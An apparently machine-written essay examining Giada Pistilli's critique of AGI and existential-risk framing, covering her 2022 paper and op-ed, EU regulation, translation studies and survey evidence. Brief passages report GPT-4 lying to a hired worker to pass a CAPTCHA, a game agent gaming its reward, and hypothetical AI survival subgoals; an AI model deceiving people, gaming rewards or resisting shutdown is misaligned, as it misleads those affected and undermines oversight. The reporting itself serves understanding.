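# Giada Pistilli's skepticism of AGI and existential-risk framing in AI debates

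## Who Giada Pistilli is and what the dispute is about

Giada Pistilli is a philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), especially chatbots and other conversational systems. For nearly four years, Pistilli was Principal Ethicist at Hugging Face, a company that runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Pistilli now works at Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

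Since 2022 Pistilli has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a goal without a clear definition or purpose, and that talk of conscious or superintelligent machines draws attention away from the harm AI systems already cause. This puts Pistilli on one side of a long-running dispute over which dangers of AI deserve attention first. This criticism is a small part of Pistilli's output. Of the 21 publications Pistilli lists, one has AGI in its title, and many of the others deal with language, cultural values, consent or the behavior of chatbots.

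### Career

Pistilli came to AI through politics, starting with a bachelor's degree in international relations at Teramo in Italy. In 2016 Pistilli spent six months as a trainee at the European Parliament, drafting amendments for its subcommittee on human rights, and then took a master's degree at Sorbonne Université in Paris, with a dissertation on AI and participatory democracy. From October 2019 to May 2022 Pistilli worked at Les Petits Bots, also in Paris, leading a team of developers and designers on ethical recommendations for French local governments' chatbots.

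Pistilli pursued a doctorate at the Sorbonne from November 2019 to March 2024, overlapping with that job. In the thesis, *For an ethics of conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pistilli argues that ethical frameworks should guide the choice of a system's initial objectives, and that developers should prioritize narrow, task-specific AI over AGI because people can oversee and control narrow systems more easily.

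During the doctorate, Pistilli co-chaired the Ethical and Legal Scholarship working group of BigScience, an open research project. Its members built BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In May 2022 Pistilli joined Hugging Face, in a job that combined research with responsibility for content moderation on the platform. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Giada Pistilli*, the research dealt with ethical and legal problems in the datasets, models and demonstrations that users shared, and Pistilli also coordinated the drafting of an ethical charter.

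By early 2026 Pistilli had moved to Mistral AI's science team to work on model behavior and how well models suit different cultures and languages, according to Pistilli's own biography. Tech Policy Press' undated author page, *Giada Pistilli*, still lists Hugging Face as the employer, probably because nobody has updated it.

Pistilli is a critic from inside the industry. BigScience, Hugging Face and Mistral have all built or distributed large language models. Mistral also sells general-purpose models, which are designed for an open-ended range of tasks and are the kind of product Pistilli questioned in 2022. However, a change of employer is not evidence that Pistilli's views have changed.

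Pistilli also has firm opinions about who counts as an ethicist. Pistilli's CV lists co-founding a French group, the Collectif des Éthiciens du Numérique, and describes it as "the first collective of true ethicists" supporting companies. The word "true" reflects a complaint Pistilli makes in *What lies behind AGI* (2022), that most of the so-called ethicists in public debate are really computer scientists.

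### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

AGI roughly means an AI system with broad abilities comparable to a human's, but definitions differ. Pistilli's 2022 paper quotes two. Shane Legg, a machine learning engineer who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes AGI as systems that aim to be "quite general, for example, as general as human intelligence". Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, in a 2007 book, define AGI without comparing it to humans, as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability, not tied to a narrow set of problems and able to generalize to fundamentally new areas. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) defines generally intelligent systems as ones that match or surpass human intelligence, which sets a standard for performance as well as breadth.

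The differences matter because a system can be broad without being very capable. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would attempt almost any task in English text, so OpenAI called its interface "general-purpose", but the model was clearly not the equal of a person. Pistilli's paper uses AGI in a sense close to this, setting human intelligence aside and taking the term to mean multiplying the capabilities of a system that processes natural language. Its objections therefore apply to a product that developers could already use in 2022, and only by extension to a future machine with human abilities.

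The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original science to wisdom and dealing with others. *What good superintelligent AI* (2025) treats this definition as canonical. Bostrom leaves open whether such an intellect would have any subjective experience. This is easy to miss because popular discussion often links superintelligence with consciousness. In *Debating Whether AI is Conscious Is A Distraction from Real Problems*, Pistilli (2022) describes audiences who raise conscious AI and superintelligent machines at nearly every talk. But on Bostrom's definition, a machine could be superintelligent and feel nothing, so a good reason to doubt machine consciousness is not by itself a reason to doubt superintelligence.

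The supposed path from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement. Once an AI system is good enough at AI research, it would help design a better one, which would be better still at AI research, and the cycle would speed up. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Extinction is the best-known case, but the term also covers a world where everyone survives but machines permanently make all the important decisions.

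### AI ethics and AI safety

Two research communities study the dangers of AI. Researchers in AI ethics work mainly on present harms, justice and accountability. They study discrimination by automated systems, disinformation, and the pay and conditions of the people who label training data. People already suffer these harms, so researchers can ask who caused them, who should answer for them and what rule might have prevented them.

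AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing severe harm, including through loss of human control. Much of their concern comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting a system to do what its developers want when the instructions capture that only imperfectly. Brookings gives the example of a computer racing game in which developers rewarded a program for collecting points, assuming this amounted to rewarding it for winning. The program went round in circles collecting points instead of hurrying to the finish.

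The mistake is harmless in a game, but the fear is that it could be repeated in a far more capable system. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of extreme risks, argues that a generally intelligent system would form its own subgoals in pursuing whatever goal its developers gave it. Controlling its environment and staying switched on would help it achieve almost any goal. Bengio considers a subgoal of survival "the most dangerous scenario". Bostrom's well-known illustration is a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips. It diverts resources from everything else, works out that people will want to stop it, and comes to treat them as a threat. The system would not have to be malicious or conscious to do this, only highly capable and given a badly chosen goal.

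Testers have seen much milder versions. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Without being instructed to lie, GPT-4 told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment. Cases like this blur the boundary between the communities, because a machine that deceives a worker is a present problem and possibly a sign of worse to come.

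The dispute is mostly about which AI risks should take priority. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and manipulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, made a similar complaint about the AI summit that the British government was then preparing. The organizers had centered the summit on "safety", a word that Carnegie associated with fears of superintelligence, and had passed over democracy, privacy, labor and human rights. Carnegie also worried that this theme would shut important voices out of the policy debate.

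Brookings agrees with them on the order of priorities but does not call the risk an illusion. It argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems but must still deal with existential risk before anyone builds generally intelligent systems. That ranking depends largely on advanced AI being far away. Brookings could point to a March 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. It also held that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. That second claim no longer holds, because as of late 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. Anyone who wants to put present harms first now needs an argument that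 does not depend on a long timeline.

### The two statements of 2023

The dispute reached a wide public in the spring of 2023 through two short documents that people often mention together. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. Its signatories, including Bengio, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether humanity should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace it, and whether it should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

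On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement with hundreds of prominent signatories. They said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no request for a pause, a law or a new institution.

The letter demanded a specific action with a threshold and a minimum length, while the statement ranked a risk. Someone could sign the statement and oppose a pause, or want a pause for reasons unrelated to extinction. Opposition to "existential-risk framing" can therefore mean several things, from doubting that the risk is real to objecting to listing it alongside certain other priorities.

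According to Brookings, safety was a focus of the international AI conferences of 2023 and 2024, but policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. Some campaigners were still concerned about it. In October 2025, a group of public figures, including the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am, called for a ban on superintelligence, as L'Indipendente reported in *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025). Their short statement combines concerns familiar from AI ethics, such as economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties, with the central fear of AI safety, possible extinction, in a single sentence.

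### Pistilli's texts and interviews

The works that bear on this dispute are few enough to list.

- Spring 2022, paper: *What lies behind AGI*, ten pages in the journal *Éthique et Numérique*, on the moral problems of AI systems without a defined purpose. Pistilli (2022), in a summary of *What lies behind AGI*, restated it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute on 2 June.
- 16 June 2022, op-ed: Pistilli's article in Tech Policy Press on machine consciousness as a distraction. It followed a Twitter thread on the same frustration, which had gone viral a couple of weeks earlier.
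- November 2023, podcast interview: a conversation about corporations, AI ethics and the plurality of values, which AIhub's *The Good Robot Podcast* (2023) introduces.
- 2024, doctoral thesis: the case for narrow AI over AGI, as part of a longer study of conversational systems. A book chapter of the same year, *The Moral Landscape of General-Purpose Large Language Models*, is also Pistilli's alone.
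- February 2025, co-authored paper: *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, with Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Sasha Luccioni. Pistilli and colleagues followed it with an article in MIT Technology Review.
- 2025, co-authored preprint: a paper with Stefano Palminteri on the psychological biases behind inflationary claims, which credit language models with too much cognition, and deflationary claims, which dismiss them as having none.
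- Spring 2025, press interview: comments to The Washington Post on people who feed disinformation to chatbots.
- 2026, co-authored paper: a benchmark of how chatbots behave as companions, with Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Yacine Jernite. It deals with a present use of AI and is not about AGI.

Pistilli's fullest direct statements on AGI and superintelligence are the 2022 paper and op-ed. Both appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and at least nine months before the pause letter, so neither is a reply to the statements of 2023. Their examples are GPT-3 and LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers believed was conscious. The thesis shows that Pistilli still preferred narrow AI after ChatGPT's release. The 2025 papers on agents and on bias are weaker evidence of Pistilli's personal view, since they present what a group of authors agreed to publish.

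## The objection that AGI has no defined purpose

In *What lies behind AGI*, Pistilli argues that developers are building AI systems without deciding what they are for, and that nobody can judge such a system morally until someone decides. Almost all the evidence comes from GPT-3, which Pistilli had been studying since getting access to it the year before.

### What Pistilli means by AGI

The paper starts from the American philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument against "strong AI", the idea that a suitably programmed machine would really think. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by looking up which symbols go with which. (Pistilli's retelling puts an AI in the room instead.) The answers could be perfect without anyone there understanding Chinese. Searle concluded that handling symbols by rule is not enough to give them meaning.

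Pistilli notes that "AGI" has replaced the older term but does not mean the same thing. The rest of the paper makes little use of Searle's argument, though the argument is close to Pistilli's claim elsewhere that language models create only an illusion of mind. Pistilli sees Legg's definition, which measures AGI against human intelligence, as more a philosophical position than an engineering one, because scholars have argued for centuries about what human intelligence is.

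The paper therefore uses the term for scaled-up language systems instead. It oddly describes these systems as "increasingly specialized in precise tasks", which is nearly the opposite of general. The examples make the meaning clearer. GPT-3 had one skill, continuing a text, and people could use it to chat, answer questions, sort lists into categories or summarize a document for a seven-year-old.

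Later work partly supports the complaint that the term is vague. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) compares definitions of AGI and traces their differences to choices that are partly about values, such as which tasks count most and whether an intelligent system must be able to choose its own goals. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to settle the matter with a score on which 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated person. It recommends publishing a system's whole profile alongside the score, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store long-term memories. The term can therefore be defined, at least by stipulation. But a score measures how close a system is to AGI without giving a reason to build one, so the complaint about purpose stands even if the term is no longer vague.

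### The argument from purpose

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. To judge an artefact morally, people need to know its goals.
2. A general-purpose model has no defined goal, and its capabilities are open-ended and can multiply with use.
3. Nobody can therefore evaluate it properly or put bounds on its misuse.
4. Being able to build such a system does not justify building it, and without a purpose it is hard to find anything that does.

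The reasoning behind the third step is practical. An ethicist assessing a tool would normally list its likely uses and weigh the harm each could do against the benefits, but the list for GPT-3 would be endless. Pistilli mentions spam, fake product reviews, fake news, fake social media accounts and generated homework essays, and thinks calculating the risks would be "very challenging, or even impossible" if the capabilities are infinite. This worry about control overlaps with that of AI safety researchers, although Pistilli's examples all involve people misusing a model.

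Pistilli tends to conflate a system's purpose with its capabilities. A developer could state a clear purpose for a model and still not know everything it can do. Purpose matters mainly to whether the system is worth building, while what could go wrong depends mainly on what it can do.

### Data workers and the dominance of English

Pistilli is also concerned about the treatment of the people who prepare training data. The paper quotes the researchers Goetze and Abramson, who describe crowdworkers as extremely poorly paid, without benefits or union protection, and often stuck in the work because there are few other jobs nearby. Pistilli's example is ImageNet, a famous dataset that workers labeled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

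ImageNet is not a very good example for an argument against general systems, because developers used this collection of photographs to train image classifiers, which are narrow. GPT-3 learned mostly from unlabeled internet text. The concern fits later chatbots better, since their developers pay people to rate answers and screen out abuse. An undated University of Ottawa page describes workers in the Global South who sift through disturbing material for low wages to make AI "safe". But a narrow model can need just as much labeled data, so the concern is a good argument for labor law and a weak one against generality.

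The other concern is language. GPT-3 could produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt, because it picks each word by probability. Pistilli found OpenAI's content filter inaccurate. OpenAI had reduced the problem by training the model further on small sets of texts written to reflect chosen values, which led Pistilli to ask which values the model would then pass on to its users.

GPT-3's training data was also 93% English, according to OpenAI, followed by French at 1.8%, German at 1.5%, Spanish at 0.8% and Italian at 0.6%. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) compares these figures with language use worldwide. English accounted for about 45% of the internet and was the first language of 5% of people. Mandarin was the first language of 12% but was not among the top five languages in GPT-3's training data.

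Pistilli fears a monoculture in which a few American companies spread their own values, and those of the surrounding culture, through a product they call universal. There is some evidence for this. Johnson and six colleagues, including Pistilli, gave GPT-3 texts expressing values from several countries. In some cases the output shifted the original value toward majority opinion in the United States, as recorded by the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which returns to the finding, describes this "accent" as the model's normative center of gravity. The original study was exploratory, so it is evidence that such shifts happen but not of how often.

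It is unclear how much of this bias is due to generality, since a narrow model trained on English text would have it too, and a general one can be multilingual, as Pistilli knew from working on BLOOM. Pistilli accepts that developers can fix the problem in language models, but a better mix of languages would not remove it entirely. People disagree about values within a language as well as between languages, and a company with one product for the whole world has to favor some values over others.

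### Pistilli's remedies

Pistilli wants national and international institutions to create a clear legal framework for data workers. She also wants developers of general-purpose models to state a purpose and set well-structured limits on capabilities before they automate further. The paper contains no method for setting such limits, and this gap matters because it is hard to remove one use of language from a model without affecting the rest.

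The remaining proposal is to replace AGI with "narrow AI", models that have specific capabilities and fit their context, so that each community could make a model its own. In the summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pistilli is more concrete and prefers many smaller systems, fine-tuned for particular settings, to a single monolithic one. Fine-tuning gives an existing model extra training for a particular job, so this version of the proposal still needs someone to build the broader model first.

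### Judging things that have no single purpose

The claim that moral judgment requires a defined goal is too strong as a general rule. Electricity and computers have no single purpose, but people still judge them by their uses. Someone can approve of an incubator and object to an electric chair, and regulators write safety standards for wiring and appliances without first deciding what electricity is for.

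Pistilli could reply that electricity is a bad comparison. Its main dangers are few and familiar, and a conventional computer program does roughly what someone wrote it to do. A language model has abilities that nobody chose and that people may discover only after its release. I think this reply supports a narrower claim, that judging a thing by its uses works only when somebody can foresee those uses.

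There is good evidence that people often cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, believes hacking ability is increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Misuse can also outpace regulation. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. A European ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect only on 2 December, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Calling the capabilities "infinite" is an exaggeration, but "open-ended" seems right.

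The principle that being able to build something does not justify building it is hard to dispute, but it settles little because supporters of AGI have other reasons. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), a legal paper, grants that AGI could be "overwhelmingly beneficial" as well as dangerous. The disagreement is over whether those benefits require one system that can do almost everything.

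### Testing and regulating general-purpose models

If nobody could evaluate a model without a defined purpose, regulators would have little basis for regulating one. The European Union has tried two approaches, and the older one is close to Pistilli's. The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that the law sorts AI systems into four levels of risk according to their specific uses. Software that scores exams or sorts job applications is high-risk, and social scoring is banned. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a system's "intended purpose" is fundamental to deciding whether it is high-risk. General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their providers may not have clearly excluded high-risk uses.

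The other approach regulates generality directly. In the definition quoted by the European Commission, the law covers models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the current text. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider must then also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft or tampering, and run evaluations, including adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave.

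The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The risks they cover include cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. The office may struggle to check the answers, since its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The EU can therefore already enforce its rules on models without a defined purpose, while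 many of the rules that depend on purpose do not yet apply.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes an official test of whether a model could break into a simulated company network, Zero Energy, by itself. The network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately planted any way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in all 12 runs. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do.

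This test properly evaluates a dangerous capability in a model with no single purpose, so the claim that such models cannot be evaluated is wrong as it stands. But the test also supports part of Pistilli's case, because it covers one danger that somebody thought to look for, in a model that already existed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems, in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology. That still leaves most of what people do with a chatbot untested. Evaluation of a general-purpose model is always partial, and it usually comes too late to serve as the limit Pistilli wanted set in advance.

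### Narrow models and a hospital example

*Just aware enough* (2026) argues that narrow models are easier to explain, monitor and regulate because their scope is limited, and that they are often more efficient. Translation is a good test of this because both dedicated translation models and general chatbots are used for it.

Seattle Children's Hospital wanted to translate the written discharge instructions that families take home. Staff compared a Microsoft model built only for translation with a general large language model. They chose the translation model, partly because the language team preferred its output in a small trial and partly because they feared the general model would make things up. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) then tested it on 34 real documents divided into 148 sections.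 Professional translators scored each section from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a person or the model had translated it. To pass, the model had to score less than 0.2 points below the professionals, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

The results depended heavily on the language. This table gives the share of sections with errors serious enough to affect a patient's care:

| Language | AI translation | Professional translation |
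|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

One translation turned a feeding tube into a test tube, and another warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. The Spanish version met the standard for accuracy and severity of errors, though it was less fluent than a professional translation. The other three languages failed on every measure. Pistilli has this kind of assessment in mind, with a known purpose, a standard and a clear answer for each language. American law forbids machine translation of medical documents without human review when accuracy is essential.

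A hospital can test a general chatbot in the same way. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of Claude Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged the model's translations of 100 discharge instructions to be accurate. So people can evaluate the model for this job even though it has no single purpose.

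The difference is that the translation test doesn't show whether the chatbot's other answers are safe. A parent reading the translation might ask whether the dose looks right for a small child, and the chatbot would probably answer. The hospital could test that use too, or block it by putting the model behind a page that accepts only discharge instructions. It would then have given a general-purpose model a defined purpose, even though the developer never did. But the hospital cannot stop someone else from using the same model to break into networks, so the developer and regulators have to take responsibility for that risk.

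It is less clear whether the narrow model is the better choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, found that dedicated translation tools generally scored higher than general models on medical summaries. However, they used only two invented summaries and scored translations mostly on how closely the wording matched a reference translation. The general models they tested, such as GPT-4o, are also now well out of date. I expect narrow models to remain practical for well-defined jobs with plenty of good data, but not to replace general ones.

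They also do not reliably correct the dominance of English. The Seattle team trained its model further on the hospital's own translated documents, but this improved only the Vietnamese version. The vendor did not offer extra training for Somali, the language with by far the worst results.

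## The argument that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Pistilli's other main argument is that talk of conscious and superintelligent machines takes attention from present harms, including dull ones like a hospital leaflet that is wrong in Somali. She made this argument in June 2022, when newspapers were full of stories about a Google chatbot that supposedly had feelings.

### The LaMDA episode

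On 11 June 2022 The Washington Post reported on Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer who claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, as Gorr recounts in *AI & Human Interaction*. Lemoine worked on Google's Responsible AI team and had spent months testing the system. His internal report was more cautious than the headlines. It described LaMDA as "possibly the most intelligent man-made artifact ever created" but left open whether it was sentient, according to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy*. Google insisted that LaMDA was not sentient.

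Lemoine also published an "interview" with the chatbot. In a passage that Vice reprinted, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA answered "Absolutely." The question was leading, and a system trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably agree whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript is poor evidence either way.

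Few experts took Lemoine's side. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google fired him that summer for breaking its confidentiality policy by publishing the conversations, according to Bove (2023).

### Pistilli's op-ed

Tech Policy Press published Pistilli's response five days after the Post story. In it, she explains Lemoine's belief through Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. She thinks readers should pay more attention to the game's illusion than to the intelligence. Chatbots speak in the first person because their engineers want users to feel they are talking to someone. She compares Lemoine's reaction to a small child's attachment to a blanket, which stands in for the parents when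 they are away.

The illusion can also benefit whoever creates it. Pistilli imagines a fridge that asks its owner what is for dinner and, to entice them, adds that it is hungry too and would love some pasta and broccoli.

The op-ed is an informal essay, but its conclusion depends on four claims:

1. Language models are tools that create an illusion of mind.
2. Fear of the unknown and a love of competition keep people talking about a contest between human and machine intelligence.
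3. This talk takes attention from the harms AI systems already cause.
4. Those harms have the stronger claim on people's attention.

Pistilli's complaint is about what experts tell the public, which she thinks should be calm and demystifying. She doesn't object to research comparing human and artificial brains. She also asks what purpose a conscious machine would serve, apart from proving that someone could build it. She had questioned the purpose of AGI in the same way a few months earlier.

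### Whether language models only seem to think

By 2025 Pistilli was criticizing a position that sounds a lot like the op-ed's. In *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models*, Palminteri and Pistilli (2025) disagree both with people who see language models as a big step toward AGI or even consciousness and with those who dismiss them as "mere trickster artifacts" with no real cognitive abilities. They suspect that the same biases affect both camps, including wishful thinking and the tendency to believe we understand things more deeply than we do. They recommend studying the models' cognitive abilities scientifically while staying cautious about exaggerated claims.

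In 2022 Pistilli described language models as "merely tools made so well that they manage to delude us". That is very close to calling them trickster artifacts, so the later paper revises the op-ed, though without explicitly retracting it. The paper treats cognition as an open question but keeps the doubts about consciousness and AGI. It has two authors, but Pistilli made the same point in her own name when she announced it on Bluesky, saying that people who think AGI is near and people who call the models "fancy autocomplete" probably both hold their positions because of psychological biases.

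This diagnosis doesn't settle who is right, because a belief can come from bias and still be true. People in the middle have motives too, since moderation makes a researcher look sensible.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the deflationary strategy of explaining away a model's apparent mind by pointing to how it was made, which is roughly what Pistilli does with LaMDA. They argue that the strategy works only if the explanation from training really competes with the explanation from mental states and is the better of the two.

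Grzankowski and colleagues largely accept the strategy for consciousness. Training data is full of people describing their feelings, which plausibly explains why a model can produce such descriptions without having feelings. The strategy works much less well for reasoning. A model that learns to complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is practicing a logic problem, so its training to predict the next word is no reason to think it can't reason, and may be how it learned to. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes credit language models with beliefs and desires in a thin sense, meaning internal states that represent something and play the right causal role, but they are much more cautious about subjective experience.

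Grzankowski and colleagues also disagree with Pistilli about how far to trust first impressions. They quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who draws almost the opposite lesson from Turing than she does. Harnad argues that if a lifelong pen-pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind for that reason alone. Grzankowski and colleagues treat the widespread habit of talking about chatbots as if they had minds as some evidence that they do, though better evidence can overturn it, while Pistilli thinks the habit misleads people. It does mislead people easily, as it did with ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, so it is probably weak evidence by itself.

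Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to calling a language model "just a next-token predictor". By the same logic, they joke, evolution makes humans "just next-child producers". A simple training objective can still produce a complicated system. They take no position on whether language models think, and they mention an argument that current ones probably lack consciousness. Their rebuttal therefore undermines the op-ed's description of language models as merely deceptive tools but leaves its case against a conscious LaMDA mostly intact.

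### Whether machines compete with people

Pistilli wanted experts to reassure the public that "superintelligent machines are not replacing humans, and they are not even competing with us". This was literally true in 2022, because no superintelligent machine existed, but it is much less convincing now as general reassurance about AI.

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, work that human programmers used to do. The tendency to project human traits onto machines might explain why someone thinks a chatbot is lonely, but it can't explain how AI systems write programs that run.

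This partly fits Pistilli's hope that AI would cooperate with people, since programmers can use these systems as tools. But a tool that helps its user can still take work from someone else.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Some of those companies may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Still, critics of superintelligence talk usually want people to notice present harms such as job loss, but telling the public that machines are not competing with them makes job loss harder to see.

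### Fear, competition and marketing

Pistilli blames talk of superintelligence partly on the phrase "artificial intelligence", which invites people to imagine an intelligence that rivals their own. Other critics put more emphasis on money. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University, dismisses such talk as marketing by big technology companies.

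This point has some merit, since a company that warns of its product's enormous power is also advertising it. But LaMDA is a poor example, because Google denied that its chatbot was sentient and fired the employee who kept talking about it. Marketing also does little to explain why academics with no product to sell signed the 2023 extinction statement. A claim that helps sell a product can still be true, so the motive is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it.

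### Evidence on public concern

The claim that talk of superintelligence takes attention from present harms is the easiest part of the argument to test, and the best test so far mostly contradicts it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

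Participants then rated several risks. If the distraction argument is right, people who had just read about existential risk should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how far their ratings of these harms were above or below the control group's.

| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
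| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases. Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction argument, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051).

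The June experiment is better evidence about that result because it was larger, with 4,800 participants, and each participant rated every statement. In May, each had rated only one statement per type of risk. The p-value reported for June implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of much more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, at least for readers like these.

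Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. If people ranked the risks this way before reading anything, less attention was misplaced than Pistilli's experience with lecture audiences suggested. The people who ask about conscious machines after a talk may be the ones who find the subject interesting.

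Five short news items, however, are a small dose compared with years of films and headlines. They raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and such a small increase in one worry might not be enough to displace another. The items were also about catastrophe, whereas Pistilli was complaining mainly about consciousness. Hoes's summary in a University of Zurich press release is more careful than the paper's title. She says only that people can discuss distant dangers without necessarily becoming less alert to current ones.

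Other evidence suggests that extinction doesn't hold people's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around it have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They find that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. This counts against the distraction argument, since a subject that fails to hold people's attention can't be taking much of it from anything else. But it also gives campaigners a practical reason to talk about present harms, even if they worry most about extinction.

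The LaMDA story itself drew some attention to present harms. Vice used it to write about biased algorithms, and Popular Science used it to discuss more pressing problems with the language model. Pistilli's op-ed is another example, because it responded to the news about Lemoine. These cases show that a silly story can prompt journalists to write about serious problems, but not that the balance of coverage was right.

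### Lawmakers' time and money

People can become more concerned about superintelligence and present harms at the same time, but committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money. A survey experiment can't detect these limits, so the distraction argument could still be right about governments even if it is wrong about the public.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk assessment, describes discussions of existential risk in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the British AI summit in November 2023. The journal Nature had by then published an editorial calling on people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The government discussions show that existential risk gained attention, but they do not show that attention to any other subject fell.

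The summit is the clearest case where talk of existential risk may have displaced attention to present harms. It lasted only two days, so its agenda was short, and the Carnegie Endowment had complained about the subjects left out. According to Brookings, however, policymakers had moved away from existential risk by the Paris summit of 2025.

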